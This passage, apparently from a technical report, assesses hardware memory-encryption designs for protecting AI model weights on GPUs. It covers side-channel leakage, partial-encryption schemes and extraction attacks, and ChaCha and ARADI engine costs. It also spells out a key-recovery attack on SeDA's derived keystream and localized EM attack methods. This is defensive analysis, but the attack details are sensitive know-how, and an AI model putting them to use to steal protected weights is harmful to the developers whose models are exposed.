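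Rambus' *AES-IP-3X SCA Resistant AES Accelerator Family* is evidence that masked engines can at least be fast. Rambus advertises a masked core that completes one round per cycle and has no overhead compared with its unprotected cores. The overhead claim appears to refer to speed. The cores have double-width data buses to carry two shares and a separate input for random data.

### Whether the engines would hide one another

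A GPU might need less masking than a small chip because hundreds of engines run at once. One engine draws 38 to 128 mW, around a ten-thousandth of the power of a 1,000 W GPU. If the other engines only add random noise, the number of measurements an attacker needs grows in proportion to the number of engines. With 500 engines, the attack would take about 500 times as many measurements, and the compute units would add more noise. A factor of 500 is still much less than the factor of 34,000 from Intel's masking.

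The engines may also provide less noise than this. If they all use the same key and an attacker can work out which counters they are processing, the attacker can predict their combined power, so the other engines add to the signal. Using a separate key for each memory controller would limit this. An attacker who controls the GPU's workload could also read repeatedly from one pseudo-channel and leave the other engines idle.

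An attacker can also isolate a signal by measuring close to the chip. In *Dissecting Leakage Resilient PRFs with Multivariate Localized EM Attacks* (2017), Unterstein, Heyszl and colleagues made localized electromagnetic measurements of a circuit on a 45 nm FPGA whose AES S-boxes run in parallel so that their signals mask one another. Even with densely packed S-boxes and only two different inputs per key, they reduced the search to about 2⁴⁸ keys, few enough to try. With more inputs, they recovered the key directly.

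This is the closest published test of the argument, but it covered only one small AES circuit with equal inputs to its S-boxes. A comparable test with hundreds of pipelined engines on a GPU does not appear to exist. The spacing would favour the attacker, since 256 engines along 88 mm of die edge would be about a third of a millimetre apart. To take advantage of that spacing, however, the attacker would need to get a probe close to the die while keeping the GPU cool enough to run.

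## Designs that need fewer AES engines

Several research groups have tried to protect memory with fewer AES engines by encrypting only part of the data, using each AES result to encrypt more data, or replacing AES with another cipher. At 8 TB/s, the AES-256 engines alone take up 2 to 5 mm² and draw 19 to 64 W, so the possible saving is modest even before counting any loss of security.

### Encrypting only the largest weights

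Zuo and colleagues assumed that a GPU has room for only one slow AES engine per memory controller, so they designed SEAL to leave part of the neural network unencrypted. SEAL is meant for convolutional networks, where the weights in a layer that act on one input channel form a row. It adds up the absolute values of the weights in each row and encrypts the half of each layer's rows with the largest sums. The idea comes from work on pruning, in which researchers removed the rows with the smallest sums from trained networks and regained the original accuracy by retraining. This suggests that those rows matter little.

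Encrypting the weights alone wouldn't hide them. A layer multiplies its inputs X by its weights W to get its outputs Y, and these intermediate results, called activations, also pass through memory. An attacker who reads X and Y for enough inputs can solve for the weights:

Y = X × W

W = X⁻¹ × Y

SEAL therefore also encrypts the input channel that belongs to each encrypted row. Take a layer with two input channels, where SEAL encrypts the channel X₀ and its row W₀:

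Y = X₀ × W₀ + X₁ × W₁

An attacker who can read Y, X₁ and W₁ can work out the product X₀ × W₀, but not either factor. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the encrypted weights are safe. They did not test whether an attacker could record the products for thousands of images and separate the factors statistically.

The rule is harder to follow in a language model, because at least three weight matrices in each layer usually take the same input. If an encrypted channel were multiplied by unencrypted weights in any of them, an attacker could recover the channel from the output. The designer would therefore have to encrypt the same rows in all of these matrices, even where a row's weights are large in one and small in another.

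In simulations of three image networks, encrypting everything reduced speed by 30% to 38%, while SEAL reduced it by 5% to 7%. SEAL made 39% to 45% fewer encrypted memory accesses. The same reduction at 8 TB/s would lower the number of engines needed at 1 GHz from 500 to between 275 and 305, saving about 0.8 to 2.3 mm² and 7 to 29 W.

The image networks lost little speed, but text generation would lose much more. The simulated GPU had 177 GB/s of memory bandwidth and engines for only 48 GB/s. With 55% to 61% of the traffic encrypted, those engines limit the total to 79 to 87 GB/s, less than half of what the memory can deliver, so a language model that streams its weights would run at less than half speed. To avoid this, a GPU would need engines for the whole encrypted share of its peak bandwidth. It would also have to mix encrypted and unencrypted data evenly within every pseudo-channel, since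 a long run of encrypted rows in one place would need as many engines there as full encryption does.

### How much the readable weights reveal

Zuo and colleagues tested SEAL on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They trained the networks on 45,000 images and gave the attacker another 5,000. The attacker generated 40,000 variations of these and had the protected network label them. The attacker then filled in the encrypted weights with random numbers and trained them on the labelled images, keeping the readable weights fixed.

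An attacker who could read all the weights made a copy of the network that was about 94% accurate, while one who could read none made a copy that was 75% accurate. With 20% of the weights encrypted, the copy was 80% accurate. With 40% or more encrypted, the readable weights no longer helped the attacker. Zuo and colleagues chose to encrypt 50% because of a second test, in which the attacker used the copy to design images that would fool the original network.

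In that second test, some attackers with readable weights did worse than those with none. An attacker can always ignore the readable weights, so a better attack was available. The experiment therefore shows that one attack fails, but it does not show that the readable half is useless.

*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger attack, which replaced the hidden weights with those of a public network of the same design instead of random numbers. One defence it tested hides the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values. With this defence, the attacker's copies were on average 3.91 times as accurate as copies made without any of the private weights, compared with 4.28 times when nothing was hidden. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the copy reached 90% accuracy, compared with 20% for an attacker with none of the private weights and 96% when nothing was hidden.

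SEAL hides 50% rather than 1%, so this doesn't refute it directly. But Zhang and colleagues also varied the hidden share and found no setting that was reliably safe across networks and datasets. When they hid the last layers of AlexNet, they had to hide all of its computation to match full protection on two datasets, but only 39% on two others. They attribute this to training on private data, which changes all the weights and so spreads private information through the whole network.

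Partial encryption protects compressed models less well. *TT-SEAL* (Min, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) applied SEAL's rule to two versions of ResNet-18. Encrypting about half the weights was enough for the ordinary version. The other version stored each large table of weights as a product of several small ones, and encrypting even more than 90% of its weights did not match full encryption. Compression had removed the redundancy, so each remaining weight revealed more. Language models in 4-bit or 8-bit formats have also lost some redundancy, though by a different method, and nobody seems to have tested SEAL's rule on one.

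Min and colleagues propose a method for selecting which compressed weights to encrypt. It encrypts only 5% to 16% of them, and in their tests it resisted attack as well as full encryption did. The method runs an attack on each model and encrypts more weights until the attack fails, so a stronger attack could still succeed.

There is even less evidence that partial encryption protects language models. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a file format for distributing models that supports partial encryption. The paper tests this on Qwen3-8B, which has 399 weight tensors, but it picks the tensors to encrypt at random and measures only time and memory use. It justifies partial encryption by citing research showing that a small fraction of weights carries most of a model's predictive power. Encrypting those weights would make a stolen copy unusable, but the fewer weights are missing, the less compute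 an attacker probably needs to retrain them.

*TEESlice* (2024) takes a safer approach and extends it to language models. It starts with a public model, trains small private additions, and protects only those additions. This gives the same protection as hiding the whole model, but it doesn't help a frontier developer, whose whole model is private.

Saving about 2 mm² of silicon is a poor reason to leave half of a frontier model readable. An attacker who steals that half may have a large computing budget and a good model of their own to start from, and results from small image networks are little evidence of what such an attacker could do. The developer also can't make the stolen half secret again if someone later finds a better attack.

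*CloakLM* (2026) needs no AES engines. It scatters the weights across HBM in a rearranged order, so that someone who copies the memory can't easily reassemble the model. However, the GPU still has to fetch the pieces as it needs them, and an attacker monitoring the memory wires may be able to learn the arrangement from the sequence of addresses. Zhang and colleagues recovered 95% of the weights from an earlier scheme that rearranged and transformed them to disguise them.

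### Several keystream blocks from one AES computation

Xuan, Wang and colleagues encrypt everything in *SeDA* (2025), but they run AES only once for each memory block. For a 64-byte block with four 16-byte pieces, the method works like this:

1. The engine encrypts the block's address and version number: S = AES(K, address ‖ version).
2. The hardware takes four of the round keys that AES has already derived from K. Call them k₁ to k₄.
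3. It XORs each of them with S to get four pieces of keystream: Sⱼ = S ⊕ kⱼ.
4. It XORs the keystream with the data as usual: Cⱼ = Pⱼ ⊕ Sⱼ.

The third step is needed because using S for all four pieces would be unsafe. Neural networks contain many zeros, and an all-zero piece encrypts to S. An attacker could find the most frequent ciphertext in a block, assume it is S and decrypt the rest.

Each additional piece of keystream takes 128 XORs, or about 300 simple gates, instead of another AES engine. In simulations for a 28 nm process, the area and power of conventional engines grew in proportion to bandwidth, while the new design's area and power stayed almost flat up to eight times the bandwidth of one engine. At that point it would save nearly seven eighths of both. The results appear only as a graph, whose scale ends at roughly 0.045 mm² and 24 mW. Eight pipelined engines would exceed those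 values, so the comparison is probably with small iterative engines.

At 8 TB/s and 1 GHz, the method would reduce the 500 engines to 125 for 64-byte blocks, or 63 for 128-byte blocks. With 125 AES-256 engines, the area would fall to about 0.5 to 1.3 mm² and the power to 5 to 16 W. This is the largest reduction of any proposal that keeps AES and encrypts all data.

### A flaw in the derived keystream

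The saving comes at the cost of the encryption's security. XORing two pieces of ciphertext from the same block cancels S:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂ ⊕ (k₁ ⊕ k₂)

The term in brackets, k₁ ⊕ k₂, is the same for every block in memory. An attacker who knows P₁ and P₂ in a single block can calculate it and then recover P₁ ⊕ P₂ for every other block, as if the controller had reused a counter. The attacker may not need a known block. Wherever P₁ and P₂ are both zero, C₁ ⊕ C₂ equals k₁ ⊕ k₂, so the most frequent value of C₁ ⊕ C₂ is likely to be k₁ ⊕ k₂.

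The value k₁ ⊕ k₂ can also reveal the key itself. AES-128 derives each round key from the previous one in four 4-byte words. If k₁ consists of the words a, b, c and d, then the words of k₂ are:

a′ = a ⊕ g(d)

b′ = b ⊕ a′

c′ = c ⊕ b′

d′ = d ⊕ c′

The function g rotates the bytes, looks them up in the S-box and XORs them with a constant, all of which anyone can reverse. XORing the two round keys word by word therefore gives:

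k₁ ⊕ k₂ = (g(d), a′, b′, c′)

This contains three of the four words of k₂. Reversing g gives d, and d ⊕ c′ gives the missing word d′. The attacker can then run the key derivation backwards from k₂ to K. If neighbouring pieces use consecutive round keys, 32 bytes of known data are enough to decrypt the whole memory. For AES-256, a similar calculation needs three pieces with consecutive round keys, or 48 bytes of known data.

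For designs that need more keystream, *SeDA* suggests deriving the round keys from K ⊕ (address ‖ version) instead of K, so that they differ from block to block. The flaw remains, because with AES-128 the same calculation gives K ⊕ (address ‖ version), and an attacker who knows the address and version number, which are normally not secret, can then recover K.

In a 2026 paper, Xuan and colleagues replace each single round key with the XOR of a randomly selected combination of round keys. They count 1,024 such combinations for AES-128 and 16,384 for AES-256. The simple calculation of K no longer works in general. But XORing two AES-128 combinations always gives another of the same 1,024, so two pieces of keystream in a block can still differ in only 1,024 ways. An attacker who has learned those differences from known data can try each one on any other block.

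In their 2026 paper, Xuan and colleagues start from the standard assumption that AES output looks random to anyone without the key. XORing a random-looking value with a fixed unknown value gives another random-looking value, so they argue that each piece of keystream is secure. Each piece is secure on its own, but an attacker can XOR several pieces made from the same S to remove the randomness. Xuan and colleagues also argue that including the address and version in each piece breaks any correlation, but all pieces in a block share the same address and version. No one else appears to have published an attack on the scheme, but this weakness is reason enough not to use it for model weights.

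### ChaCha

ChaCha is a cipher that produces 64 bytes from each counter value. It arranges the key, the counter and constants as sixteen 32-bit words, then mixes them with additions, XORs and rotations. The standard version, ChaCha20, has 20 rounds. ChaCha8 and ChaCha12 are faster but have a smaller security margin.

Yitbarek and colleagues synthesised all three as pipelined engines at 45 nm alongside their AES engines. ChaCha8 ran at 1.96 GHz and took 18 cycles, or 9.18 ns. That is slower than AES for a single 64-byte block, but a ChaCha engine can start a new block every cycle, while an AES engine needs four cycles to take in the block's four counters. At 1.96 GHz, one ChaCha engine therefore encrypts 125 GB/s, and 8 TB/s requires 64 ChaCha engines or 256 AES engines.

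The study gives no gate counts. The last column of the table is a rough estimate based on the number of additions, XORs and storage cells in each pipeline, and on 100,000 gates for each AES-256 engine.

| Cipher | Cycles for 64 bytes | Delay at 45 nm | Engines for 8 TB/s at 1 GHz | Gates in all engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-256 | 17 | 7.08 ns | 500 | about 50 million |
| ChaCha8 | 18 | 9.18 ns | 125 | about 14 million |
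| ChaCha12 | 26 | 13.27 ns | 125 | about 20 million |
| ChaCha20 | 42 | 21.42 ns | 125 | about 33 million |

By this estimate, a ChaCha8 engine is slightly larger than an AES-256 engine but encrypts four times as much data. In a 4 nm class process, the ChaCha8 engines would occupy roughly 0.6 to 1.4 mm² and the ChaCha20 engines 1.3 to 3.3 mm². Power would fall in proportion to area if the gates used as much energy as those in AES. However, adders often switch several times before their output settles, which could raise the energy per gate, and there is no published measurement to check this against.

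The saving also depends on how the GPU reads its memory. A GPU fetches 32 bytes at a time, so an isolated read uses only half of the 64-byte keystream block that a ChaCha engine produces. A program that streams weights reads neighbouring data, so the controller can keep the other half for the next read.

Yitbarek and colleagues prefer ChaCha8 to AES under heavy load because counters queue for the AES engine. With 18 back-to-back reads on DDR4-2400 memory, AES-128 added up to 1.3 ns to read latency and ChaCha8 added none. This probably overstates the problem, because the 1,152 bytes returned by those reads take 60 ns to cross the memory bus, and the AES engine can produce that much keystream in about half the time. On a GPU with enough AES engines for its bandwidth, queueing does not justify switching from AES to ChaCha8.

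The ChaCha design also reuses the same keystream each time the CPU writes to a given address. This is safe against a thief who copies the memory once, but not against an attacker who monitors the memory bus over time. A GPU using ChaCha would need version numbers, as it does with AES in counter mode. It couldn't use direct encryption instead, because ChaCha only produces a keystream.

ChaCha20 takes longer than the 12.5 to 15 ns of a fast DRAM read, which gives a CPU designer a reason to accept ChaCha8's smaller security margin. A GPU designer has less reason to accept it, because the roughly 160 ns available during a B300 read are enough for ChaCha20's 21 ns if the engine starts while the request is still in the queue. The GPU could then use all 20 rounds and still need about a third fewer gates than with AES-256. ChaCha20 is also widely used. Yitbarek and colleagues reported that nearly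 all encrypted web connections between Chrome on Android and Google used it at the time.

Protection against power measurements could cancel that advantage. Masked circuits handle XORs easily but not additions, and ChaCha has hundreds of 32-bit additions where AES has S-boxes. A GPU maker could build on published masked AES engines but would probably have to develop a masked ChaCha engine itself.

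### Ciphers designed for memory encryption

Other researchers have designed ciphers specifically for memory, mostly to shorten the delay. One is ARADI, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in 2024 and Greene, Motley and Weeks describe in *ARADI and LLAMA*. ARADI has a 256-bit key and 16 rounds, and its S-boxes work on 4 bits instead of 8, which makes them much smaller. With one round per pipeline stage, an engine at 65 nm has 110,000 gates, runs at 893 MHz and encrypts 114 Gb/s with a delay of 17.9 ns. Versions with several rounds per stage cut the delay to as little as 10.6 ns, but they are larger and have lower throughput.

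An ARADI engine has about as many gates as a good pipelined AES-256 engine. Both ciphers encrypt 16 bytes at a time, so at 1 GHz a GPU would need 500 engines with either. Matching 8 TB/s would take 560 of the ARADI engines described above, but 4,000 copies of the commercial AES core in the same comparison, because that core is unusually slow. It has 125,000 gates and encrypts only 16 Gb/s. It runs at 238 MHz, a tenth of the speed of Yitbarek and colleagues' AES engine in the next process generation.

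Avanzi, Dunkelman and Ghosh, in *A Note on ARADI and LLAMA*, also find that ARADI has no major area advantage over AES. They put AES's area multiplied by its delay at 1.3 to 3.7 times ARADI's, and note that QARMA, an older cipher for memory encryption, does about as well as ARADI. Avanzi designed QARMA, so he isn't a neutral judge of this comparison.

*The QARMA Block Cipher Family* (Avanzi, 2017) introduces QARMA, a cipher that accepts a tweak, such as the memory address, as a separate input. With direct encryption, a GPU using QARMA could avoid the 125 extra engines that XTS needs at 1 GHz to compute a tweak for every 64 bytes. In counter mode, QARMA saves no engines because its larger version, like AES, works on 16-byte blocks.

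ARADI has had much less public testing than AES, and the NSA has not explained its design choices. Avanzi and colleagues criticise the lack of any security claims that outsiders could check. *Differential-MITM Attack on 14-round ARADI* (Ghosh, Michel and Naya-Plasencia, 2025) extended the best known attack from 12 of the 16 rounds to 14. The full cipher remains unbroken, with a margin of only two rounds. The benefit to a GPU would be a shorter encryption delay, but counter mode hides most of that delay anyway.

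ARADI's companion mode, LLAMA, would increase the number of engines. It adds authentication without the large multipliers of AES-GCM by running the cipher again on every 16-byte piece of ciphertext, plus once more for each tag. A 64-byte block with its own tag then takes nine cipher operations instead of four, so 8 TB/s would need 1,125 engines at 1 GHz. These would have about 124 million gates, compared with roughly 93 million for the equivalent AES-256 engines and multipliers.
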